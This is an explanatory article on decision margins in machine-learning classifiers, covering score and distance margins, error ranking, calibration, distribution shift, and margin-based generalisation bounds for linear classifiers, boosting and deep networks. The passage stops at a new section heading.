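# Decision margins as predictors of reliability beyond the training distribution

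## What is a decision margin, and what might it predict?

A decision margin measures how close a model is to giving a different output. Some margins measure how far the model's top score leads the runner-up. Others measure how much an input would have to change before the top choice changed. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when the designers of a handwriting recognition system used the gap between its two best scores to decide which inputs to reject (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*).

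Score margins take almost no extra computation, since a model computes the scores anyway, and they can be measured without knowing the right answer. This makes them an attractive way to flag possible errors. A model learns from one set of examples, the training data, but the inputs it later receives may come from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a user trying to fool it. Whether a wide margin is still informative on those inputs depends on the type of margin and on what one wants to predict.

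### From scores to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling a photograph "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the input through many steps of arithmetic using numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes such a network in two parts. The larger part turns the input into a list of numbers, called its features or representation (768 of them in one common image model). A final linear layer combines the features into one raw score, or logit, per class. The class with the largest logit is the model's decision. A language model does the same at every step of a text, with each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) as a class.

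The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6, and the probabilities come to about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Three measures of how decided the model is follow at once:

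- The **logit margin** is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 1.5.
- The **confidence**, or maximum softmax probability, is the probability of the top choice, here 0.80.
- The **confidence gap** is the top probability minus the runner-up's, here 0.62.

The logit margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide them, so p₁/p₂ = exp(z₁)/exp(z₂) = exp(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits. Taking logarithms gives log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂. In the example, the model gives "cat" about 4.5 times the probability of "dog", and the natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5.

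Confidence also depends on the logits of classes ranked below the top two. If the fox logit rose from 0.5 to 2.5, equal to the dog logit, the logit margin would stay at 1.5 but confidence would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. With only two classes, the logit margin and confidence determine each other.

All three measures also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit, to 8.0, 5.0 and 1.0 here, keeps "cat" as the top class and changes no decision on any input, but it raises confidence to about 0.95, the logit margin to 3.0 and the confidence gap to 0.90. Two models can therefore agree on every photograph and still have very different confidence. Rescaling can even change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, though it never changes which has the larger logit margin.

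### Margins as distances

A decision boundary is the set of points at which the two leading classes tie. The model predicts "cat" on one side, for example, and "dog" on the other. The logit margin is the difference between the two classes' scores, which does not by itself give the distance to that boundary.

The final layer shows what is missing. Write h for the feature vector of an input. The logit of class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ a constant. The lead of class i over class j is then (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ). If h moves straight towards the boundary between the two classes, each unit of movement reduces the lead by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The distance to the boundary is therefore the lead divided by that length:

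distance = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The **feature-space margin** is the smallest such distance over all rival classes. The rival with the nearest boundary need not be the runner-up. In the example, "cat" leads "dog" by 1.5 and "fox" by 3.5. If the cat and dog weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the dog boundary is 1.0 away. If the cat and fox weight vectors are 7 apart, the fox boundary is only 0.5 away, although "fox" has the lowest score. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) states that the logit margin is an exact substitute, proportional to the feature-space margin, if every pair of weight vectors is equally far apart.

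Even a true distance in feature space has an arbitrary unit. Mouton (2024) explains in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that one can multiply one layer's weights by a large constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant. This leaves the network's decisions unchanged but can make the distances measured between those layers arbitrarily large. Comparing the feature-space margins of two networks therefore requires a common scale.

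The **input margin** avoids this problem by measuring the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. For an image, "size" may mean the largest change to any single colour value or the straight-line distance over all of them, and a margin is hard to interpret without knowing which. Nobody can compute the input margin of a deep network exactly in the general case, because it would take too much computation. Researchers instead search for a nearby input on which the decision changes. The distance to any such input is an upper limit on the margin, because a closer one may exist. Whether inputs with large logit margins also have large input margins depends on how the developers trained the network.

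Unlike the margins so far, the **training margin** depends on the correct label. It is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, on an example from the training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) use this definition in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. If the photograph with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 shows a dog, its training margin is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, while its logit margin is still +1.5. Raw training margins also need a scale, because Bartlett and his co-authors found similar raw margins whether a network had learned true labels or random ones.

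Papers use these names inconsistently. Mouton complains that authors use "margin" interchangeably for gaps between outputs, distances in input space and distances inside the network. Even the more specific terms vary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), "logit margin" means the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, which can be negative. Liang and colleagues define a plane for each class, and their "geometric margin" is the difference between the largest and second-largest distances from the features to these planes. This is not, in general, the distance to the decision boundary.

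### Four things a margin might predict

Suppose the model classifies the photograph as a cat with a logit margin of 1.5. An operator might treat this margin as evidence for four different claims.

The most modest claim is that **the decision will not flip**, meaning that the top choice will stay the same after a change to the input, the model's weights or the rounding in its arithmetic. For "dog" to overtake "cat", the margin of 1.5 between their logits must close, so a disturbance that shifts every logit by less than 0.75 cannot cause a flip. This is true for any classifier, whatever the photograph shows.

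A model can be wrong and stay wrong under every small disturbance, so stability does not imply that **the decision is correct**. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured this in language models that judge other models' answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model from OpenAI, kept its verdict on 80.9% of items when the positions of the answers changed, but it was right both times on only 61.0%. It was wrong both times on the other 19.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge from Anthropic, that share was 1.6%. Stability is therefore a fair proxy for correctness only when a model is already good at the task. Asking several models does not remove the problem, because they may all agree and be wrong (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026).

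A margin can still help find errors if wrong predictions tend to have smaller margins than right ones. That tendency is enough for error ranking, which means ordering predictions so that the wrong ones come lowest. An operator with time to check a tenth of the cases by hand can then choose those with the smallest margins.

**How probable the decision is to be correct** is a stricter question because the answer must be a number. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual share of correct predictions, so about 80% of all predictions with confidence 0.80 should be right. The doubled logits show why good ranking does not guarantee calibration. The original and doubled models make the same decisions and so have the same accuracy, but their confidence for the cat photograph is 0.80 and 0.95, respectively. At most one of those figures can match the share of correct predictions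 on photographs like this one.

The remaining claim concerns **the accuracy of the whole model on a new dataset**. A company may have ten thousand photographs from a new camera and no labels for them. If the model's confidence were calibrated on those photographs, its average would be a good estimate of accuracy. The estimate can be exactly right even when confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, as when a model reports a confidence of 0.70 on every input and is right on 70% of them. Conversely, a score may rank every error below every correct answer without showing how many errors there are.

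Separate fields have studied these questions and sometimes conflated them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reviewed four lines of work that shared the stated aim of catching a classifier's mistakes. They found that work on predictive uncertainty often combined error detection and calibration in a single score. They also found that work on unfamiliar inputs tested whether a method could recognise outliers rather than errors, even though a model may classify an outlier correctly and get an ordinary input wrong.

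### How inputs can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the inputs the model receives in use. Different kinds of shift can affect margins in very different ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for any given input does not. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images may be used at night (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) also includes changes over time, such as when a malware detector built on software from 2017 is used on software from 2018 and 2019. Sometimes the new inputs lie closer to the decision boundary, and the smaller margins are then a useful warning of errors. But inputs can also fall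 far from the boundary on the wrong side, where the model is wrong despite a large margin.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines label shift as a change in how common the classes are, while the members of each class look the same as before. Suppose half the patients in the training data had a disease, and the model gives one scan a 0.80 probability of showing it. If that probability was accurate for the training population, scans like it are four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred is ill, the same scan implies odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. The model's logits and margin are unchanged, but its top choice now has about a 96% chance of being wrong.

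A similar but less extreme pattern occurs in a public collection of retinal scans. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that many of their models' wrong predictions on these scans stayed the same after small changes to the image. The official training and test sets contain the classes in different proportions, and correcting for that closed about 40% of the gap between the models' consistency and their accuracy.

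**Unknown classes.** Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that can answer only "ape" or "bear" and is given a picture of a meerkat or a house number. Softmax divides all the probability between the two listed classes, so the answer is wrong however large the margin. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for this. Liang and colleagues call it label shift, which readers may confuse with a change in class frequencies.

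**Changed correlations.** A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In chest X-rays, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the text on the image can correlate with the diagnosis in one dataset but not in another. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example with coloured shapes, where every square in the training data is red and every heart is blue, but all combinations occur at test time. A model that has learned colour instead of shape will classify a red heart as a square. Its margin may well be large, because this kind of correlation raises confidence in the label that went with the feature in training, as *Change is Hard* (2023) shows in a formal model of such shifts.

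**Adversarial inputs.** An attacker alters an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier's decision changes. Experiments commonly limit the change in each colour value to at most 8 on a scale of 255. Some researchers count these inputs as a covariate shift, since the right label stays the same. They still deserve separate treatment because, unlike natural changes such as nightfall, they can be chosen to defeat a particular model. An attacker with access to the model can search for inputs on which its scores are misleading.

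### How to tell whether a margin predicts anything

The table lists five predictions, from the largest logit margin to the smallest, to show how researchers test whether a margin predicts errors.

| Logit margin | Prediction | Share accepted if the cut-off falls here | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 1.0 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
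| 0.4 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If right predictions count as positive, the table's three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs of one right and one wrong. The right prediction has the larger margin in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives an example on a realistic scale, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 92.92% of the test images correctly, and its confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.923. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so this figure doesn't indicate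 performance under shift.

Interpreting an AUROC also requires knowing what counts as a positive case. Ngnawé and colleagues use it to measure how well the logit margin identifies inputs on which an attacker could flip the model's prediction. A high AUROC there shows that the margin predicts these flips, but not whether it predicts errors.

**The risk-coverage curve** is used in selective prediction, where a model answers only when a score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The last two columns of the table give the points on the curve as the threshold falls. Selective risk does not always rise with coverage. Accepting the fourth prediction, which is correct, lowers it from 33% to 25%.

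Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. For the five predictions, the area is the average of the last column, about 0.20. Shin and Kim warn that a more accurate classifier has a smaller area even if its score ranks errors no better, so they subtract the area that a perfect ranking would achieve with the same number of errors. Here a perfect ranking would give 0.13, so about 0.07 of the area is due to the margin's imperfect ranking.

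**Calibration error** measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes the usual method, which is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error is the average difference, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. For example, if 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 50% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in both bins. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because it gives a false sense of security.

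The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. If there are too few, overconfident and underconfident predictions can fall in the same bin and cancel out. If there are too many, some bins hold so few predictions that their measured accuracy is mostly noise. The average can also hide a large gap in one range of confidence. In the example, the larger of the two gaps is 0.20, almost twice the average, and it occurs among the less confident predictions, where an operator is most likely to be deciding whether to accept an answer.

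## Do large margins on training data predict accuracy on new data from the same source?

For some kinds of classifier, large training margins provably limit the error rate on new inputs if they come from the same source as the training data. This limit applies to the model's overall error rate and can't be used to tell which individual decisions are right. The proof is simplest for linear classifiers, which decide using a single weighted sum of the input's features. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to extend it to more complex models, with mixed success.

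### Why a large margin helps a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, predicts the sign of w·x, where x is the input's list of features and w is a list of weights. If w has length 1, w·x is the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, and the training margin of an example with the correct label y is y(w·x).

A hard-margin support vector machine picks the weights w that make the smallest training margin as large as possible. The soft-margin version allows small or negative margins on some examples, at a penalty, because real data often has no boundary that separates the classes perfectly.

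To see why margins matter, first consider a classifier that someone fixed before looking at any data. If it is wrong on 1% of all inputs, its chance of getting 1,000 random examples right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. Training, however, searches through many classifiers and keeps one that fits. With 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck could be 1,000 times as high, about 4%. With a million, this reasoning gives no guarantee.

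In general, suppose there are N candidates and n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the examples has a true error rate of at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A linear classifier can have infinitely many different weight vectors, so N is infinite and the formula is useless as it stands. A large margin solves this problem because the classifier still works after a coarse rounding of its weights, and there are only finitely many rounded classifiers. The argument has four steps:

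1. **Compress.** Multiply the weights and every input by the same random matrix, which reduces each of them to k numbers. For most inputs, this barely changes w·x.
2. **Round.** Move each compressed weight to a nearby multiple of 1/√k. The number of possible results is finite and grows exponentially with k.
3. **Compare margins.** Suppose the first two steps change scores by less than γ/2. A training example with a margin above γ then keeps a margin above γ/2. A new input that the original classifier gets wrong has a margin below γ/2 under the rounded one.
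4. **Count.** Because the list of rounded classifiers is finite, the share of training examples with margins below γ/2 is close to the share among all inputs from the same source. With high probability, this is true of every classifier on the list at once.

If nearly all training margins are above γ, few new inputs can be misclassified. The size of the guarantee depends on k. Leaving out constants, the chance that compression and rounding change a given score by more than γ/2 is about exp(−γ²k). To make this chance negligible, k must be about ln(γ²n)/γ². Since ln N is roughly proportional to k, the formula above gives an error rate of around ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). This rate doesn't depend on the original number of features, which is why a support vector machine can use a very large number of features without necessarily overfitting.

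### The bounds for linear classifiers

Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first bounds of this kind in 1999. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, restate them for inputs of length at most 1. If every training margin is at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

err ≤ c · ( ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

If some margins are smaller, the bound becomes

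err ≤ s + c · √( ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

The symbols are as follows:

- **err** is the true error rate, meaning the probability of misclassifying a new example from the distribution that produced the training data.
- **n** is the number of training examples, drawn independently from that distribution.
- **γ** is a margin between 0 and 1.
- **s** is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ.
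- **δ** is the probability of drawing such an unlucky training set that the bound fails.
- **c** is a fixed constant, which need not be the same in each bound, and **e** is the base of natural logarithms.

Larsen and Schalburg's own bound covers both cases and all margins γ from 1/√n to 1:

err ≤ s + c · ( √( s · ( ln(e/s)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(e·γ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

When every training margin is above γ, s is zero and the square root vanishes. The leading term is then ln(e·γ²n)/(γ²n). For a million training examples and a margin of 0.1, γ²n is 10,000 and the term is about 0.001. At a margin of 0.01, γ²n is 100 and the term is 0.056, so a margin ten times smaller makes the term about 55 times larger. The corresponding terms in the 1999 bound are 0.019 and 1.9, the second of which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. All four figures omit the constant c, so they show how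 the bounds change with the margin but are not usable guarantees.

A few small margins raise the bound only slightly. If 1% of the million examples have margins of 0.1 or less, the bound, again without the constant, is 0.010 + 0.0024 + 0.001, or about 1.3%. The terms with δ are negligible here. One may choose γ after training, because the bound holds for all values of γ simultaneously. A larger γ shrinks the later terms but increases s.

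The 2025 bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor using γ, n and s alone. A 2020 result had already shown that for nearly every combination of these quantities, there is some distribution on which a classifier with those margins can have an error rate about as high as the bound allows. But the bound describes the worst case, and a particular classifier may do far better.

Margins must also be measured relative to the size of the inputs. If the inputs have lengths of up to R rather than 1, γ becomes γ/R in every formula. Otherwise, measuring the same features in smaller units would appear to improve the guarantee.

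### The dispute over boosting

Boosting combines many simple classifiers, often decision trees, into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known early version, adds one tree per round, each time giving more weight to the training examples that earlier trees got wrong. If the voting weights add up to 1, an example's margin is the total weight of the trees that vote for the correct label minus the largest total for any wrong label. It ranges from −1 to 1.

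AdaBoost's test error often kept falling after it had stopped making mistakes on the training data. This was puzzling because an earlier analysis, which measured complexity by the number of trees, implied that test error should eventually rise. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a dataset of letters. Training error reached zero after five trees, when the test error was 8.4%. By 1,000 trees the test error had fallen to 3.1%, even though the combined classifier contained more than two million tree nodes.

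The margins, however, were still changing. After five rounds, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5. After 100 rounds, none did. Schapire and his co-authors explained the falling test error by these growing margins and proved a bound to support this. In the notation above, with θ for the margin in a vote and |H| for the number of possible base classifiers, it is

err ≤ s + c · √( ln(n)·ln|H|/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

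The bound does not depend on the number of trees in the vote. The proof resembles the rounding argument but uses sampling. It replaces the full vote with an equal vote among a few hundred trees, each drawn at random with probability equal to its voting weight. For an example with a margin of 0.5, the chance that 300 such draws change the margin by more than 0.25 is less than 1 in 5,000. A small random sample can therefore stand in for the full vote, and there are far fewer possible small samples than possible votes. Smaller margins need larger samples, in proportion to 1/θ². Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for numerical predictions and offered them as an explanation of the shape of the error curves.

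The statistician Leo Breiman tested this explanation in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999). He proved a sharper bound for the case where all training margins exceed some minimum, and he designed an algorithm, arc-gv, that provably makes the smallest training margin as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was usually higher. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete. He also pointed out, as *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (2019) recounts, that the bounds were "greater than one in all practical cases", so they did not rule out other causes.

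Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five datasets and confirmed the result. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar measurements, arc-gv had a minimum margin of 0.97 and a test error of 7.7%, while AdaBoost had a minimum margin of 0.77 and a test error of 3.5%. Arc-gv's margins were larger across the whole distribution, not just at the minimum.

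But they also found that arc-gv built deeper trees than AdaBoost. Breiman had limited every tree to the same number of leaves but had not controlled for depth. On ionosphere, the average depth was 8.9 for arc-gv and 7.2 for AdaBoost. Deeper trees come from a larger set of possible trees, so |H| is larger and the bound is weaker. The individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets.

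Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, so neither algorithm could build more complex trees than the other. AdaBoost now had much larger average margins on every dataset, for example 0.20 against 0.05 on one set of handwritten digits. Arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four. This fits the view that the whole distribution of margins matters more than the minimum, but the support is weak because most of the differences in error were tiny. On those digits, AdaBoost's average margin was four times as large as arc-gv's, but its test error was 6.28% against 6.38%.

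Theory then caught up with this view. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that uses the same quantities as the 1998 one but is sharper than both it and Breiman's. It can use any point in the margin distribution, so a handful of examples with very small margins need not spoil it. In November 2025, Larsen and Schalburg closed nearly all of the remaining gap in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. When every training margin is above θ, their bound is

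err ≤ c · ( ln|H|·ln(θ²n/ln|H|)/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

It matches an earlier lower bound except when n is extremely large compared with |H|. As with linear classifiers, this settles what margins can guarantee in the worst case.

The worst case is a poor guide to the boosting methods that people use most. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular gradient booster, using trees with the same number of leaves. On a dataset of forest types, LightGBM had an average margin of only 0.028, against 0.170 for AdaBoost, but a test error of 2.9%, against 3.3%. LightGBM also had smaller average margins and lower test error on the other three datasets. Tree depth could not explain these results, because LightGBM's trees were at least as deep as AdaBoost's.

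Grønlund and colleagues explain this result by how the two methods vote, though they do not claim it is the only possible explanation. Each AdaBoost tree casts a full vote of +1 or −1 on every example. A LightGBM tree gives values close to zero on nearly all examples, and only about 1 in 5,000 of its predictions exceeds 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose the first tree classifies an example correctly with a full vote, and the next 99 trees, with equal weights, vote zero on it. The prediction stays the same, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.01 because the margin is an average over all 100 trees. Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound that takes the size of these votes into account. In favourable cases the bound depends on 1/θ instead of 1/θ², and its ranking of the two algorithms agreed better with their test errors.

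The boosting results are consistent with the theorems but weaken the rule of thumb that people drew from them. Larger margins improve the guarantee when everything else stays the same, but two learning algorithms rarely differ only in their margins.

### Why deep networks need normalised margins

It is not obvious which margin to use in a deep network. Rescaling the logits changes every training margin without changing any decision, so we can't infer anything about generalisation from a raw margin of 5 until we know how sensitive the network's outputs are. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) stresses the need to relate the scale of the weights to the scale of the outputs.

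For a linear classifier, the solution is to divide the margin by the length of w. In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended this to deep networks with their spectrally normalised margins, and Neyshabur and colleagues proved a similar bound by a different method. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a limit on how much the whole network can magnify a change to its input. Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, state both bounds in the form

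err ≤ (training loss at margin γ) + O( √( (B²R² + ln(n/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ).

Here B is the length of the longest input, and the O( ) omits a constant. The training loss fully counts misclassified examples and partly counts correctly classified ones with margins below γ. R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a factor that depends on their other norms. Scaling up the final layer now increases γ and R together, so it brings no apparent improvement.

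The raw margins of networks trained on true and random labels looked alike, but normalising the margins separated the two groups. The normalised margins were closer to zero for random labels, as expected if the margin reflects how hard the task was to learn.

The difficulty is that R can be large. If ten layers can each stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the product of those factors is 1,024. With 50,000 training examples and inputs of length 1, the main term is about 1,024/(γ·√50,000), or 4.6/γ. Even a margin of 4.6 would give an error bound of 1, before we include the constant and the other factor in R. The network may be much less sensitive than this on real inputs, because consecutive layers need not stretch the same direction most. Lyu et al. found that the product was orders of magnitude larger than an older complexity measure based on the size of the network. They derived a different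 bound that depends on the ratio of the margins' standard deviation to their mean, which doesn't change when all margins grow by the same factor.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, instead changed the definition of the margin. Their all-layer margin m is the size of the smallest disturbance, applied across all layers at once, that makes the network misclassify a training example. The disturbance adds a vector δᵢ, multiplied by the length of layer i's input, to the output of each layer i. Its size is √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) for k layers. The margin is zero if the network already misclassifies the example.

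For a network with no training errors, the bound is, up to constants and small terms,

err ≤ (C₁ + … + Cₖ)/√n · √(average of 1/m²) · ln²(n),

where Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i, typically through the size of its weights. The complexities are added instead of multiplied. The network's sensitivity still matters, but it enters through m, which reflects its behaviour around actual training examples and not the worst conceivable input. The average of 1/m² gives great weight to fragile examples. One example with an all-layer margin of 0.01 contributes as much as 10,000 examples with margins of 1. The drawback is that finding the exact minimum in a deep network is hard, so Wei and Ma also derived a lower limit on m from quantities that are easier to measure.

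### Predicting the generalisation gap

The margin in a bound can track how well networks generalise even when the bound is too loose to use. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* by trying to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, from the training data and the network alone.

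They first estimated the distance from each correctly classified training example to the decision boundary. At a given layer, this estimate is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, divided by the rate at which changing that layer's representation could reduce the difference. They then divided each layer's distances by the overall spread of its representations, so that rescaling a layer would have no effect. They summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers, including the median and the quartiles. Using the input and three hidden layers gave 20 numbers per network. They took the logarithms of these numbers and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from them.

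The researchers trained 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained another 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To obtain a wide range of gaps, they varied settings such as width and learning rate, and they trained some of the convolutional networks with a fifth of the labels corrupted. The gaps ran from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks, 6 to 13.5 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 1 to 75 for those on CIFAR-100. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for, with a penalty for using more numbers.

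| Margin information in the formula | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output layer, spectrally normalised | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

The formula also worked on networks the researchers had left out when fitting it, with R² values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. For the residual networks on CIFAR-10, using several layers mattered far more than normalisation. Normalisation probably added so little partly because the formula uses logarithms. Rescaling a layer adds the same constant to all five of its logarithms, and a linear formula can cancel that constant by subtracting one logarithm from another.

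These results showed that margins contain a lot of information about generalisation within a family of similar networks. They did not give a universal formula, because the researchers had to fit the formula separately for each group, using networks whose test accuracy they already knew. They acknowledged that the comparison with the spectral margins is somewhat unfair to the theory, because a bound is meant to be a safe upper limit, not an accurate estimate.

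### What larger comparisons found

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), some of whom had worked on the 2018 study, ran a much stricter test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, and compared over 40 measures of complexity. They criticised the 2018 study because its networks did not vary in depth within a group, some had very different training errors, and its formula had to be fitted to known results. In the new study, they trained every network to the same training loss.

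A measure that detects only a network's depth can rank a collection of networks fairly well if deeper ones tend to generalise differently, even though it cannot distinguish two networks of equal depth. To avoid being misled by this, the researchers compared networks that differed in only one training setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. They calculated that a depth-only measure would score 0.11 this way, compared with 0.362 on an ordinary rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

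Under these controls, many measures based on the size of the weights predicted generalisation poorly. A bound based on the product of spectral norms, similar to the one from 2017, had a strongly negative correlation with generalisation, so networks with worse bounds tended to generalise better. The theorem is still valid, since a loose upper limit can rise while the true error falls, but the bound is not a reliable way to tell which network is better. Measures of sharpness, which track how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, were the best predictors overall.

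Later work has questioned those measures too. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) interprets the 2019 scores as evidence that even measures combining sharpness and weight size explain little. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, because small changes in training can alter them drastically while test error hardly changes. Their examples include the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network, both on its own and divided by the margin. They trained a 50-layer residual network on small images of clothing. Under SGD with momentum, a common training algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. Under Adam, another common algorithm, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate by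 a factor of ten raised it to between 100,000 and a million.

The ratio of path norm to margin also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. It drifted down under SGD and up under Adam, although the test errors were similar. Zhang and Louis suggest that training can keep increasing the scale of the logits after the network's decisions have stopped changing, and that Adam amplifies this. Gradient descent is known to drift towards the largest normalised margin in some simpler settings, but in a deep network a change in a margin measure doesn't necessarily reflect a change in accuracy.

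These studies are now mainly of historical and theoretical interest, because a developer can measure a model's accuracy on data from the same source much more easily by holding out 10,000 labelled examples and counting the errors. The standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point, whatever the network's architecture or margins. Margin theory was meant to explain why models generalise and to help design better ones, and it was always of limited use for measuring accuracy when held-out labels were available.

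### Where the proof needs a shared distribution

Every bound in this section assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs. The proofs need this assumption when they use the share of small margins in the training set to estimate the share among all future inputs, much as a random poll is used to estimate the views of a population. If the future inputs come from another distribution, the training set is not a random sample of them, and the bounds don't apply.

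The other steps still hold after a shift. For any input of length at most 1, compression and rounding are as unlikely to change the score by γ/2 as they were before, so the rounded classifier will still agree closely with the original. But the training data no longer shows how often either is right.

Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of object by colour alone, and colour matches the label in all one million training examples, each with a margin of 0.8. The leading term of the 2025 bound for linear classifiers is about 0.00002. Now suppose the manufacturer swaps the two colours. Every new input is as far from the boundary as before but on the wrong side, so every margin is −0.8 and the error rate is 100%. More training data from before the swap would make the bound smaller but would not prevent any of these errors.

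We can extend the bound to a new distribution if we know how much it differs from the old one. The error rate on the new distribution is at most the old error rate plus the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If 90% of the new inputs come from the old production line and 10% from one with swapped colours, the error rate can rise by at most ten percentage points, and in this example it rises by the full ten. We can't get the 10% figure from the training margins, because they would be the same if the manufacturer had never changed the colours.

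## When does a margin guarantee that a decision will not change?

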